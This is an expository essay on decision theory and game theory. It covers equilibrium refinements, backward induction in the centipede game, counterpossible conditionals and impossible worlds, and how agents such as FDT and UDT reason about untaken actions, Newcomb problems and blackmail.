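The incumbent threatens a price war. If the entrant believes the threat, it stays out, because 0 is better than −1. The incumbent then gets 4 whatever it planned to do if the entrant came in. Neither company can do better by changing only its own plan, so their plans form a Nash equilibrium. But if the entrant did come in, the incumbent would do better to share. The statement "if the entrant comes in, the incumbent does what is best for it" is true of this equilibrium only because the entrant stays out.

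When players can see all earlier moves, the usual remedy is subgame perfect equilibrium. It requires each plan to be best from every point in the game onward, including points that play never reaches. This rules out the threat, so the entrant comes in and the incumbent shares.

Reinhard Selten's "trembling hand" (1975) gets the same result by giving every point in the game some chance of being reached. Suppose the entrant means to stay out but comes in by mistake with probability e. Planning a price war is then worth 4(1 − e) − e = 4 − 5e to the incumbent, and planning to share is worth 4(1 − e) + 2e = 4 − 2e. The two plans tie when e is zero, but sharing is better for every e above zero. Selten's equilibrium allows a plan only if it is a best reply to each plan in some sequence of trembling plans whose trembles shrink to zero.

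### Beliefs about a mistake

The trembling hand works well here because there is only one way to enter. Suppose the entrant can come in prepared or unprepared, and the incumbent can't tell which before it responds. In each cell, the entrant's payoff comes first:

| Entrant's choice | Incumbent shares | Incumbent starts a price war |
|---|---|---|
| Stay out | 0, 4 | 0, 4 |
| Enter prepared | 2, 2 | −1, −1 |
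| Enter unprepared | 1, 2 | −2, 3 |

A price war is now worthwhile against an unprepared entrant. If p is the probability that an entrant is unprepared, fighting has an expected payoff of 3p − (1 − p) = 4p − 1 and sharing has a payoff of 2, so the incumbent should fight if p is above 3/4. But p is conditional on entry, which has probability zero if the entrant was certain to stay out.

Sequential equilibrium, which David Kreps and Robert Wilson introduced in 1982, makes such beliefs part of the solution. Each player has a plan and, at each point where they might have to move, a belief about how play got there. The plan must be best given these beliefs. The beliefs must be limits of the beliefs that the ratio formula gives when every move has positive probability.

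In this game, that condition permits any value of p. If the entrant enters unprepared with probability e and prepared with probability e², then p = e / (e + e²), which tends to 1 as e tends to 0. The incumbent then fights, so the threat again keeps the entrant out. Swapping the two probabilities makes p tend to 0, and the incumbent shares. The entrant then does better by entering prepared, so staying out is no longer an equilibrium.

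Sequential equilibrium allows the incumbent to believe that the entrant came in unprepared, even though coming in prepared gives the entrant a payoff 1 higher whatever the incumbent does. This is because its test for beliefs depends on the structure of the game and not on the payoffs. A stricter test would rule out beliefs that attribute a clearly inferior choice to a player when another explanation is available. In this game, that leaves only the equilibrium in which the entrant comes in prepared and the incumbent shares. Often, though, the possible explanations are two equally bad mistakes, and the stricter test doesn't help to choose between them.

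Milchtaich (2026), in *Agnostic Sequential Rationality*, objects more generally that players have to justify their plans by their beliefs but don't have to justify their beliefs about points that play never reaches. He therefore proposes a stricter equilibrium in which each plan must be best under every belief that passes Kreps and Wilson's test. The price war fails this requirement because it is the wrong reply to a prepared entrant.

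This demand can be too strong. If staying out paid the entrant 3, it would stay out whatever the incumbent planned. Neither reply is best under every belief, so no equilibrium of Milchtaich's kind exists, even though the outcome is obvious. He therefore also allows solutions that leave the incumbent's reply unspecified, which seems sensible, since the entrant's choice doesn't depend on the reply.

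### A surprise in the centipede game

In the centipede game, two players take turns to end the game or pass, and the total payoff grows as they pass. According to *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games* (2025), Rosenthal introduced it in 1981 to show how counterintuitive backward induction can be, and Binmore named it after a version with 100 moves. Here is a version with three:

| How the game ends | Ann gets | Bob gets |
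|---|---|---|
| Ann ends it at move 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Bob ends it at move 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Ann ends it at move 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Nobody ends it | 3 | 6 |

Backward induction starts from the last move. At move 3, Ann would end the game to get 4 instead of 3. Bob can foresee this, so at move 2 he would end it to get 4 instead of 3. Ann can foresee that, so she ends it at move 1 and gets 2 instead of 1. Both would have been better off if they had reached move 3.

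Suppose Ann passes at move 1, although Bob was certain she wouldn't. Let q be the probability he now gives to her passing again at move 3. Passing is worth 6q + 3(1 − q) = 3 + 3q to him and ending the game is worth 4, so he should pass if q is above 1/3.

If Ann thinks Bob may react this way, she has a reason to pass at move 1. If he passes with probability r, her expected payoff from passing is 4r + (1 − r) = 1 + 3r, which is more than 2 when r is above 1/3. So the conclusion that a rational player never passes can give a rational player a reason to pass. But if Ann passes for this reason, Bob should expect her to end the game at move 3, so q should be low and he shouldn't pass.

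Trembles determine what Bob should do only through what we assume about them. In Selten's approach, slips at different moves are independent, so Bob treats Ann's pass as an accident, expects her to end the game at move 3, and ends it himself. But if Ann might also be someone who always passes, with probability e, and a slip at any one move has probability e², then q tends to 1 as e tends to 0, and Bob should pass. If we swap the two probabilities, q tends to 0.

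### Aumann's theorem and its critics

Robert Aumann gave backward induction its best-known defence in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995). He proved that if players can see every earlier move and their rationality is common knowledge, play follows the backward-induction path. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

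As *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (2022) explains, Aumann's model has a set of possible states, and each player knows only that the actual state is one of a certain group. Players know their own plans in full. Aumann's definition of rationality covers every point in the game, including points a player knows play won't reach. So in the centipede game, Ann plans to end the game at move 3 if play gets there. Bob knows this and plans to end it at move 2, and Ann knows that, so she ends it at move 1.

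Capretta, in *Common Knowledge as a Coinductive Modality*, checked the theorem with Coq, a program that verifies proofs. Critics accept the proof but question what the premises imply about a player who has just seen a surprising move. Pacuit and Roy point out in lecture slides that however Bob explains Ann's pass, rationality is not common knowledge once she has made it. The theorem's premise can hold before the game starts, but it no longer holds if play reaches move 2.

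Philip Reny argued that in many games rationality can't remain common belief at every point the players might reach. Cristina Bicchieri's *Backward Induction without Common Knowledge* describes this as a consistency problem. If Bob's theory of the game implies that Ann ends it at move 1, adding the fact that she passed produces a contradiction, and in classical logic he could then conclude anything about what she will do next.

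One reply is that backward induction needs less than common knowledge. *A Necessary and Sufficient Epistemic Condition for Playing Backward Induction* (1994) shows that each player need only know that the players are rational at later moves. Bob can then accept that Ann's pass was irrational and still end the game. But he must still be sure she will be rational at move 3 after seeing her act irrationally at move 1, which is what the critics question.

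Binmore, in *Rationality and Backward Induction*, considers it generally accepted that rational players need not stick to backward induction after someone has departed from it. Robert Stalnaker went further and proved that common knowledge of rationality, even at every point in the game, does not imply backward induction. A different game illustrates how this can happen:

| How the game ends | Ann gets | Bob gets |
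|---|---|---|
| Ann ends it at move 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Bob ends it at move 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Ann ends it at move 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Nobody ends it | 3 | 3 |

By backward induction, both players always pass and get 3. But suppose Bob expects Ann to end the game at move 1. If she passed, he would conclude that she was irrational and that she might end the game at move 3, leaving him with 0, so he would end it at move 2 and get 1. Ann knows this, so she ends the game at move 1 and gets 2, although she would pass if she reached move 3. Each player would act rationally at every point, given the beliefs they would have there, and both can know all this.

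Bob's suspicion is wrong, but it keeps Ann from passing, so he never finds out. In this respect the suspicion resembles a spurious counterfactual, though neither player has made a logical mistake or chosen badly given their beliefs.

Aumann proved that common knowledge of rationality implies backward induction, and Stalnaker proved that it does not. Halpern's *Substantive Rationality and Backward Induction* shows that both are right, because they interpret "if Bob had to move, he would act rationally" differently. Aumann judges Bob's choice by Bob's actual beliefs, while Stalnaker judges it by the beliefs Bob would have if play reached him, which can include new doubts about Ann. If a surprising move never changes what players think possible about later moves, backward induction follows on Stalnaker's reading too.

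Stalnaker's reading seems the relevant one for a player who has to reply to a surprising move, since the player has already seen the move. Aumann's reading gives the right advice when surprises are isolated slips. *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (2026) similarly objects that backward induction analyzes each point in a game without using what earlier moves reveal. It proposes an equilibrium in which players choose complete plans, draw conclusions about each other's plans from the moves they see, and allow for this when choosing.

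With real opponents, Bob can often avoid conditioning on an event of probability zero. When Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey ran the first centipede experiment in 1992, people behaved very differently from what backward induction predicts. Bob can therefore give Ann's pass a positive probability from the start, and estimate q from how often people who pass once pass again.

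## What would follow if something impossible were true

A rational Ann never passes at move 1 of the centipede game, but passing is logically possible. By contrast, if a deterministic program returns 10 on some input, there is no possible world in which it returns 5 on the same input. *Functional Decision Theory* compares this with the sum 6288 + 1048, which is 7336 in every possible world.

An agent choosing between a $5 bill and a $10 bill needs to know what it would get by taking each one. If the agent is a deterministic program, a statement about what would happen if it took the bill it actually leaves is a counterpossible, a conditional whose antecedent is logically impossible. An agent that doesn't know its own code can still treat both choices as open. Once it knows the code and has worked out which bill it takes, the supposition that it takes the other contradicts what it knows.

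The agent could instead ask what would happen if it ran a different decision procedure, which is at least possible. But in Newcomb's problem, the predictor has studied the procedure the agent actually runs. For the prediction to match the choice, the agent has to imagine that the predictor expected the real procedure to behave like the substitute. The agent is then asking, once again, what would follow if the real procedure had a different output.

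People often seem able to say what would follow if something impossible were true. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of P = NP, the claim that computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. If it were true, much of the cryptography on the internet would fail. This conditional seems right, and would still seem right after a proof that P and NP differ. But given such a proof, P = NP would imply in classical logic both that the cryptography fails and that it survives.

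### The closest worlds

The standard account of counterfactuals comes from Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis. *Williamson on Counterpossibles* (Berto, French and colleagues, 2017) illustrates it with "if it hadn't snowed last night, John's train wouldn't have been late". This is true if the train is on time in all the closest possible worlds without snow, which are roughly those that differ from the actual world no more than the lack of snow requires. A world where the driver also overslept is further away, so it doesn't affect whether the sentence is true.

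When the "if" part of a conditional is impossible, there are no closest worlds to check, so the conditional is vacuously true. For a program that takes the $10, "if it took the $5, it would get 5" and "if it took the $5, it would get a million" are both true.

The view that all counterpossibles are true is called vacuism. Lewis's theory implies it, and Timothy Williamson is its best-known current defender.

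### Hobbes and the sick children

The philosopher Thomas Hobbes believed he had squared the circle, which means constructing a square with the same area as a given circle using only a ruler and compass. This is impossible. Daniel Nolan used it to argue against vacuism with a pair of conditionals like these:

- If Hobbes had secretly squared the circle, sick children in the mountains of South America would have cared.
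- If Hobbes had secretly squared the circle, sick children in the mountains of South America would not have cared.

The second seems true and the first false, since the children would never have heard about it. Vacuists have to say that both are true.

Williamson agrees that the first conditional seems false, but he attributes this to a rule of thumb by which people who accept "if A, then B" tend to reject "if A, then not B". The rule works well when A is possible but misleads them when A is impossible. Similarly, "every golden mountain is a valley" sounds false but is vacuously true, because there are no golden mountains.

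Berto and colleagues reply that the rule makes wrong predictions. "If it were raining and not raining, it would be raining" seems true, and so does the version that ends "it would not be raining". The versions that end "it would be Tuesday" and "it would not be Tuesday" both seem false. Someone following Williamson's rule would never accept both members of a pair, and would reject one only after accepting the other. The comparison with golden mountains also assumes that there are no circumstances, even impossible ones, in which Hobbes squares the circle, which is the point in dispute.

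Torza (2026) defends vacuism but disputes part of Williamson's account. People commonly judge a conditional by supposing the first half and asking whether they would then accept the second. Williamson thinks this method is bound to fail for counterpossibles. Torza argues that Williamson's assumptions would make all our judgments about necessity and possibility trivial. Weakening an assumption about how people evaluate inconsistent statements removes this problem, and the method then need not fail.

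Williamson also thinks the examples fail on reflection. Suppose someone asks me what 5 + 7 is, and I answer 11. "If 5 + 7 were 13, I would have got the sum wrong" seems true. But if 5 + 7 were 13, then 5 + 6 would be 12, and subtracting one from each side eleven more times gives 0 = 1. So if I gave 0 right answers, I gave 1, and I got the sum right after all. Berto and colleagues answer that the two conclusions need different assumptions. The conclusion that I got the sum wrong needs only the question, my answer and the fact that 11 is not 13. The conclusion that I got it right also needs the ordinary rules for adding and subtracting one, which seem doubtful in a world where 5 + 7 is 13.

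The strongest arguments for vacuism concern logic. Normally, if certain things would be true under a supposition, whatever follows from them would be true too. A contradiction entails every other contradiction, so if 2 were both equal and not equal to 3, it would be both raining and not raining. Anyone who finds this absurd has to restrict the principle. Berto and colleagues apply it only when the supposition is possible, which leaves ordinary reasoning unchanged.

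Proofs by contradiction are harder for critics of vacuism. If there were a largest prime, p, then the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to p, plus 1, would be prime, because no number from 2 to p divides it, and also composite, because it is larger than p. Mathematicians readily say "would" here, but Williamson asks why these steps should still work if arithmetic were so different that there was a largest prime. Berto and colleagues reply that the context determines which facts we hold fixed. We hold the usual facts about multiplication fixed in a proof, but we can't hold all of them fixed when we discuss what the physical world would be like if there were a largest prime.

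Berto and colleagues seem to have the stronger argument about how people use these conditionals. But an agent needs some of these conditionals to be false even if vacuists are right about English. If every conditional about taking the $5 is true, they can't help the agent compare it with taking the $10.

### Worlds where logic fails

Nolan, Berto and others make some counterpossibles false by adding impossible worlds. In Berto and colleagues' model, the usual rules apply in possible worlds, so "A and B" is true there exactly when A and B are both true. For an impossible world, the model lists which sentences are true, and the list can include "A and B" without including A. A counterfactual is true if its second half holds in all the closest worlds where its first half holds, and these worlds may be impossible. The claim that the children would have cared is therefore false if they don't care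 in at least one of the closest worlds where Hobbes succeeds.

*Impossible worlds are here to stay* (2026) answers further objections from Williamson, including one to theories that state separately what makes a sentence true and what makes it false. The paper replies that these theories need only state what makes a sentence true.

It is hard to say which impossible worlds are closest. A common principle is that every possible world is closer than any impossible one. This leaves ordinary counterfactuals unchanged, but it doesn't rank the impossible worlds against each other. For example, a program that actually takes the $10 might take the $5 and get $5 in one impossible world, and take the $5 and get $1 million in another. The model allows either world to be the closest.

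In conversation, context can settle which worlds are closest, but an agent's designer has to put the answer into the program. For the two bills, the sensible choice is to hold the universe's program fixed and let the agent's output vary. In Newcomb's problem, the designer must also decide whether the output of the predictor's copy of the agent varies, which determines how many boxes the agent takes. So a rule for which worlds are closest would have to settle one of the main disputes in decision theory.

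Huang and Wen (2026), in *Stratified Counterpossible Logic*, divide worlds into three layers. The first contains worlds that are possible in the fullest sense, the second contains worlds that obey classical logic but change something essential, such as the atomic number of gold, and the third contains worlds where logic can fail. Gold has atomic number 79, but it seems right that if it had atomic number 50, it would still be a metal. A theory that puts all impossibilities in worlds where logic can fail can lose this inference. A stronger version of their logic requires every supposition to hold in at least one world, so no conditional is true just because its supposition holds in none.

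An agent's untaken action is hard to place in these layers. "This program returns 5" doesn't contradict itself, so a world that obeys classical logic could include it. But it contradicts the program's code combined with the axioms of arithmetic, so that world would have to drop part of the code or part of arithmetic. Huang and Wen's logic doesn't determine which, just as Popper functions allow probabilities conditional on null events but don't determine their values.

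### A node for the algorithm

Some theorists have tried to build the answer into the agent's model of the world. In Judea Pearl's version of causal decision theory (CDT), the agent evaluates an act by setting the act's node in a graph of causes and effects, ignoring what would normally cause the act, and following the arrows to the act's effects. Functional decision theory (FDT), which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed, does the same with a node for the output of the agent's decision procedure. Arrows run from this node to anything that computes or predicts the output.

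Two working calculators, one in Paris and one in Tokyo, must give the same answer to 6288 + 1048, even if neither affects the other. Subjunctive dependence is functional decision theory's (FDT's) term for this relation. If both calculators are pink, however, that is a coincidence, and choosing a green one in Paris would not have changed the color of the one in Tokyo.

Suppose an agent plays the Prisoner's Dilemma, with Critch's payoffs, against an opponent that makes the same choice as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite choice otherwise. With an arrow from the agent's procedure to the opponent's choice, the values are:

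EU(cooperate) = 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6

EU(defect) = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4

The agent cooperates. A CDT agent holds the opponent's choice fixed, so defecting always looks better by 1.

The method also works for the choice between the $5 and $10 bills. The graph has an arrow from the procedure's output to the payoff, which is $5 for one output and $10 for the other. The agent sets the output node to each value in turn and takes the $10. It never derives the output from its own code, so setting the node doesn't create a contradiction that could be used to prove a spurious payoff.

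But nobody has a general rule for drawing the graph. Soares and Fallenstein describe two obstacles. First, the agent has to recognise every copy of its algorithm, even a deliberately disguised one. The opponent that copies the agent 80% of the time is harder still to represent, because the graph also needs a separate source of randomness. Second, the agent has to know how changing one algorithm's output would affect others. This is clear for a program that calls the agent's code, but not for a person with a rough idea of how the agent thinks.

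Pearl explained how to learn causal relationships from observation and experiment. A doctor can give a drug to some patients and not others, but no experiment can make a fixed program return a different output on the same input. *Functional Decision Theory* calls learning what would follow from a different output "perhaps the largest open problem" for the theory.

Yudkowsky and Soares consider the difficulty technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, and people have some idea of how others predict them. These examples are encouraging, but a mathematician who doesn't know whether a conjecture is true still has two possibilities to consider, while an agent that has already calculated its output has only one.

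Demski and Garrabrant explain that the five-and-ten problem looks easier from outside because anyone who describes it has already divided the world into an agent and a universe with a gap where the agent goes. An outside observer can fill the gap with a different agent and see what happens. The agent sees only one world, with no gap, so it can't observe how the payoff depends on its choice.

### Counting the steps in a proof

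Another approach keeps the agent's code among the assumptions and tries to limit what follows from the contradiction. It began with Garrabrant's conjecture that short proofs identify the real consequences of an action. Eisenstat refuted this conjecture with an example.

*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* tries to rescue the idea by deliberately starting from inconsistent axioms. Every sentence then has a proof, and so does its negation, but one proof may be much shorter. Let d(B) be the length of the shortest proof of B. A sentence should score close to 1 if its proof is much shorter than its negation's, and this formula has that property:

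score of B = d(not B) / (d(B) + d(not B))

In Eisenstat's example, the first action yields 10 if Peano arithmetic (PA) is consistent and 0 otherwise, and the agent takes the second action. If we add as axioms that PA is consistent and that the agent takes the first action, we can prove in a few steps that the utility is 10. The known proof that it is 0 needs Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, so 10 correctly gets the higher score. But Eisenstat found a counterexample to this version too.

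The choice between the two bills shows another weakness. Suppose the agent really takes the $5, and we add the axiom that it takes the $10. The direct proof that it gets 10 has 1,000 characters, and the shortest proof of a contradiction has about 10,000. Any sentence follows from the contradiction, including "the payoff is not 10". The payoff of 10 scores 10,000/(1,000 + 10,000), or about 0.91, which makes it clear that taking the $5 was a mistake.

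If the universe runs a calculation that makes the direct proof a million characters long, the shortest proof that the payoff is 10 also goes through the contradiction. Both proofs then have about 10,000 characters, and the score falls to about 0.5. A payoff of 0 scores about the same. The method therefore works only if the agent's code is harder to analyse than the universe.

This limit is sometimes reasonable. A mathematician can say a good deal about what would follow if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, because its proof is so long. But proof length doesn't explain how mathematicians reasoned mostly sensibly about sets before Bertrand Russell found his paradox, since their axioms lead to a contradiction in a few lines.

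*Counterfactual Induction* builds a similar idea into a logical inductor. It argues that people who wonder how a lumber shortage in Estonia would affect pencil prices imagine the shortage, rather than estimating the probability of both events and dividing by the probability of the shortage. The method assigns values to outcomes in impossible worlds, but these values need not behave like probabilities. For example, if exactly one of four outcomes must occur, each can still have a value of 1/2. The values then add up to 2 instead of 1, so an agent can't use them directly as weights when calculating expected utility.

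### Leaving the contradiction out of the model

An agent could use a simplified model to make decisions, much as people plan a trip without representing every neuron that affects their choice. In this model, "I take the $5" and "my code returns 5" are a single fact that the agent can make true or false, and the details that would contradict this are left out. Offered a $5 bill and a $10 bill, the agent compares 5 with 10 and takes the $10.

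The same idea works for ordinary counterfactuals. To work out whether the floor would be dry if a vase had not broken, a reasoner should delete the fact that it broke, and anything that implies it, before adding "the vase did not break". There may be several ways to do this, with different results. An engineer can treat the choice as part of the design, but a general theory would have to specify which deletions are right.

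A simplified model can also leave out something important. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* considers an agent that might overheat if an action requires too much computation. A model without the agent's transistors may omit this danger, while one that includes them brings back the conflict between the supposed action and the physical process that determines the real one. A good simplification has to include the risk of overheating without bringing back that conflict. Machines that are good at building models may learn to simplify this way without a theory, as people apparently do, but that wouldn't explain what makes a simplification correct.

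### Two ways to avoid the question

Jessica Taylor has proposed two ways to do without impossible worlds. In Taylor's example, a robot learns that its source code is A. It takes action X, though it thought it could take Y. Later it simulates A and finds that A outputs X in that situation. If the robot still claims that it could have taken Y, it seems to need a world in which A outputs Y there, which is incoherent.

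On the first view, counterfactual nonrealism, there is no fact about what would have happened if the robot had taken Y. Before acting, the robot is uncertain what it will do, so it can compare its options using material conditionals that it can't yet show to be vacuous. Once it knows that it takes X, all its conditionals about Y are vacuously true. This makes the robot's choice hard for others to judge, because an observer who can already predict the action will find the same conditionals vacuous.

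Nonrealism doesn't solve the five-and-ten problem, because an agent can become certain before it acts that it will take the $5, and that certainty can be self-fulfilling. Taylor accepts that a nonrealist agent probably needs the chicken rule, which makes it vulnerable to Troll Bridge. Demski recommends replacing the material conditionals with conditional probabilities that don't come from the ratio formula. But the agent still needs a way to set these conditional probabilities for actions with probability zero.

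Taylor came to prefer the second view, policy-dependent source code. One program can't produce two different policies, so if the robot had a policy of taking Y in that situation, its code would have been something else, say B, and it would not have found that its code was A. The world in which it takes Y is then coherent. But the past must also be different in that world, because the programmers must have written B, and something must have led them to do so.

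Accepting policy-dependent source code blocks the spurious proof about the two bills. The proof relies on the agent's code, but an agent that accepts this view thinks its code would be different if it took the $10, so the proof wouldn't apply. The agent can then see that taking the $10 pays 10, without using the chicken rule.

Choosing B is difficult. Demski imagines an agent that has often chosen between two paths and learned that the left one pays $10 and the right one $5. To consider going right, the agent has to imagine having code that goes right despite this experience. The most likely world with such code may be very different from the real one, and going right might pay $100 there. The agent would then go right and get $5 instead of $10.

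Taylor replies that it is stranger to imagine code that maximises money and still chooses the right path than to imagine that the agent isn't a maximiser. Demski answers that how strange the world is doesn't matter. The agent is choosing between two paths in front of it, and the money available in a very different world doesn't affect what they pay. Demski's objection seems right, because the agent would otherwise be choosing an action for what it suggests about the world, as an evidential decision theory (EDT) agent does when it gives up smoking in Smoking Lesion.

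One way to limit the problem is to change the code as little as possible, so that B is the same as A except that it outputs Y in this one situation. Taylor accepts this as a version of the view. An agent considering the $10 then imagines a slightly altered program in an otherwise familiar world, expects to get $10, and takes it. But this resembles the earlier guard that compares altered copies of the agent, so the designer must again specify which copies and predictors also change. The troll at the bridge could also treat a special case in the code as a dumb reason for crossing.

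## Observations and environments that could not occur

An agent's theory can rule out observations as well as actions. Sometimes the theory is wrong, and the agent sees something it had ruled out. In other cases the theory is right, but the best choice still depends on what the agent would do if it saw such a thing.

### A signal the prior left out

Suppose a delivery robot is approaching a crossing and expects the signal to be red or green. It has two hypotheses about the road:

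| Hypothesis | Prior | Red | Green | Amber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Quiet | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |

If the signal is green, Bayes' rule gives

P(busy | green) = (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 0.11

If the signal is amber, the same rule gives

P(busy | amber) = (0.5 × 0) / (0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0) = 0/0

The robot then has no beliefs about the traffic, so it can't compare crossing with waiting.

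Choosing a whole policy in advance doesn't help. Suppose the robot's best response is worth 2 at a red signal and 10 at a green one. The prior probabilities of red and green are 0.55 and 0.45, so a policy with the best response to both is worth

0.55 × 2 + 0.45 × 10 + 0 × (the value of what it does at amber) = 5.6

The total is 5.6 whether the robot waits at amber or drives into the traffic. Every response to amber is therefore optimal, so a proof that the robot follows an optimal policy does not limit what it does when it sees amber.

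A real program's behavior may depend on incidental details of its code. In standard computer arithmetic, 0/0 gives the value "not a number", and testing whether that value is larger than another always returns false. So a loop that keeps the best option found so far would keep whichever option it started with.

The designer can guard against this by adding a third hypothesis, "something else", with a small prior such as 0.001. If this hypothesis gives amber any nonzero probability, its posterior probability is 1 once the robot sees amber, however small its prior. The robot's behavior at amber then depends entirely on what the hypothesis implies about traffic, so the designer still has to decide what an unforeseen signal means.

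A prior that gives the true world probability zero can also mislead an agent even when Bayes' rule is still defined. In an example from *Infra-Bayesianism distillation*, the world consists of two bits, and an agent considers 00, 01 and 10 possible but gives 11 probability zero. The true world is 11. When the agent sees that the first bit is 1, it applies Bayes' rule and becomes certain, wrongly, that the second is 0. The update becomes undefined, at 0/0, only if the agent then looks at the second bit.

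The same post argues that every real agent's prior leaves out the true hypothesis, because a complete hypothesis about the world would include a complete model of the agent, which couldn't fit inside the agent. A reader replied that programs can contain compressed descriptions of themselves, as quines do. The post's other argument, which seems stronger, is that an agent can't work through a hypothesis that needs more computation than the agent has, and the true hypothesis probably does.

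### What "if you saw a full box" means

In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, the agent can see what both boxes contain. One always contains $1,000. A perfect predictor has put $1,000,000 in the other if and only if the agent would take only that box on seeing it full.

An agent that would take both boxes on seeing the million never sees it. The statements "if this agent sees the million, it takes both boxes" and "if this agent sees the million, it takes one box" are therefore both true when read as material conditionals. The predictor needs a reading on which only the first is true.

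*Transparent Newcomb's Problem and the limitations of the Erasure framing* points out that the literal problem leaves nothing to decide, because anyone who really sees a full box set up by a perfect predictor will take one box. To make it a choice, people usually allow that the agent may be a simulation to which the predictor shows a full box. A reader wrote a short program to show that taking both boxes is then a consistent outcome. The post's author agreed with this reading but thought it needed defending, since the problem usually says "you see a full box" without mentioning simulations.

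If the agent is a program, the question is what it returns given the picture a camera would take of a full box. This question has a clear meaning because the program has an output for that input even if no camera ever takes the picture.

It still matters which input the predictor tests. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* considers one version in which the predictor tests the agent's response to a full box and another in which it tests the response to an empty one, leaving the box empty only if the agent would then take both. In a further version, the predictor predicts what the agent will actually do, and fills the box if it expects the agent to take one. The payoffs in dollars are:

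| If empty, takes | If full, takes | Predictor tests "full" | Predictor tests "empty" | Predictor predicts the actual choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one | one | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| both | one | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 or 1,000 |
| one | both | 0 | 1,001,000 | impossible |
| both | both | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

A defiant agent takes one box if it sees that the big box is empty and both if it sees that the big box is full. A predictor of the agent's actual choice fills the big box if it predicts that the agent will take one box, and leaves it empty if it predicts that the agent will take both. The defiant agent makes either prediction false, so no perfect predictor of this kind can set up the boxes for it. "Whenever a perfect predictor of this kind sets up the boxes, the defiant agent gets a million" is therefore vacuously true, and so is the same sentence with "nothing"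 in place of "a million". Allowing the predictor a 1% error rate doesn't help, because it would be wrong about this agent every time.

If an agent instead always does what the box announces, either announcement would come true, so the description of the problem doesn't determine the agent's payoff.

In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, an agent can defy the prediction by taking both boxes when the large one is full and only the large one when it is empty. This is the best policy if the predictor tests only the agent's response to an empty box, and the worst if it tests only the response to a full one. We therefore can't judge how well a decision theory handles transparent boxes without specifying which response the predictor tests.

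### Scoring whole policies

Suppose the predictor decides whether to fill the box by predicting how the agent would respond to seeing it full. An agent that follows updateless decision theory (UDT) compares policies before looking at the boxes. Policies that take one box on seeing a million earn a million, so the agent takes only that box and leaves the visible $1,000. The functional decision theory (FDT) of Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) gives the same recommendation. Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends taking both boxes. Evidential decision theory (EDT) may give no recommendation, because an agent who sees a full box and trusts the predictor assigns probability zero to taking both.

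A policy's response to a full box affects its score even if the agent never sees a full box, because the predictor tests that response. Nothing in the delivery robot's world tests the response to an amber signal, so choosing a policy by its score does not determine that response.

A policy also has to specify what to do after each observation. In *UDT1.01*, Diffractor (2024) distinguishes plannable observations, where an agent could plan its reaction ahead of time, from unplanned ones, where it couldn't or didn't. An updateless agent needs some other method for unplanned observations.

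The main objection to scoring policies is that it makes an agent act for the sake of situations it knows are not real. Schwarz argues in *On Functional Decision Theory* that someone who sees the million knows that taking both boxes pays $1,000 more, and that what the box would have contained if they were a different kind of agent is irrelevant to that choice.

Schwarz also describes a victim who can pay a blackmailer $1 to avoid ruin. Under FDT, the victim should refuse, because a blackmailer who expects a refusal is unlikely to make the threat. Schwarz observes that the value FDT assigns to refusing comes from cases where nobody blackmails the victim and there is nothing to refuse.

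Suppose a blackmailer demands $1 and ruins anyone who refuses, which costs them $1,000,000. The blackmailer always approaches people who would pay, and approaches people who would refuse only by mistake, with probability e. A policy of paying costs $1 and a policy of refusing costs $1,000,000 × e on average, so refusing is better if e is below one in a million. If e is zero, a refuser never has to refuse. If e is small but positive, a few refusers lose $1,000,000 to save $1, and Schwarz thinks their choice is insane.

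He accepts that an engineer deciding what kind of agent to build should consider that a reputation for refusing blackmail prevents some of it. But he adds that the best design depends on the environment, since someone could offer bad options only to agents known to follow FDT. This answers the claim that FDT agents always do best, but the engineer still has a good reason to build an agent that refuses blackmail where blackmailers are good at predicting how it will respond.

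### Conditioning on a rule

An updateless agent that reasons by conditional probability has to work out what its prior implies about a rule such as "if I see a full box, I take one". Scott Garrabrant has compared ways of doing this. Suppose there are two possible observations and two acts, and each of the four combinations has probability 1/4. Treating "if I see the first observation, I do the first act" as a material conditional rules out one combination and leaves the other three with probability 1/3 each. The probability of the first observation falls from 1/2 to 1/3 because the rule is vacuously true when the other observation occurs, although the agent has only decided how to respond to the first.

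This can lead to bad decisions. Suppose a letter contains bad news with probability 1/2, and the agent thinks it would scream at bad news with probability 0.1 and otherwise stay calm. Conditioning on each rule as a material conditional gives

P(bad news | "if the news is bad, I scream") = 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.5) ≈ 0.09

P(bad news | "if the news is bad, I stay calm") = 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.5) ≈ 0.47

The agent would therefore plan to scream, because the plan seems to make bad news unlikely.

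Garrabrant prefers to move the probability of the excluded combination to the combination of the same observation and the required act. Each observation then keeps its probability of 1/2, so planning to scream does not affect the news. But an agent that conditions this way believes its responses never affect what it sees. This is false with transparent boxes, where the predictor fills the box if the agent is disposed to take only that box. Garrabrant suggests applying the rule to the agent and to the copy in the predictor's head at the same time, but finds this unsatisfying because the agent has to know in advance where all its copies are.

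### Bomb

William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* gives a harsher version of the objection. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death, and Right is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor, long dead, simulated the agent and put a bomb in Left if and only if the simulation took Right. She erred only once in a trillion trillion cases, and she left a note saying that she had predicted Right. The agent is alone in the universe and will never face a predictor again.

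Under FDT, the agent should take Left, because if its decision procedure returned "Left", the simulation would almost certainly have done so too, and Left would be empty. Under CDT and EDT, the agent should take Right. FDT violates a principle MacAskill calls Guaranteed Payoffs, which he argues a theory should at least satisfy. Under this principle, an agent with no uncertainty about its situation or its payoffs takes the act with the highest payoff.

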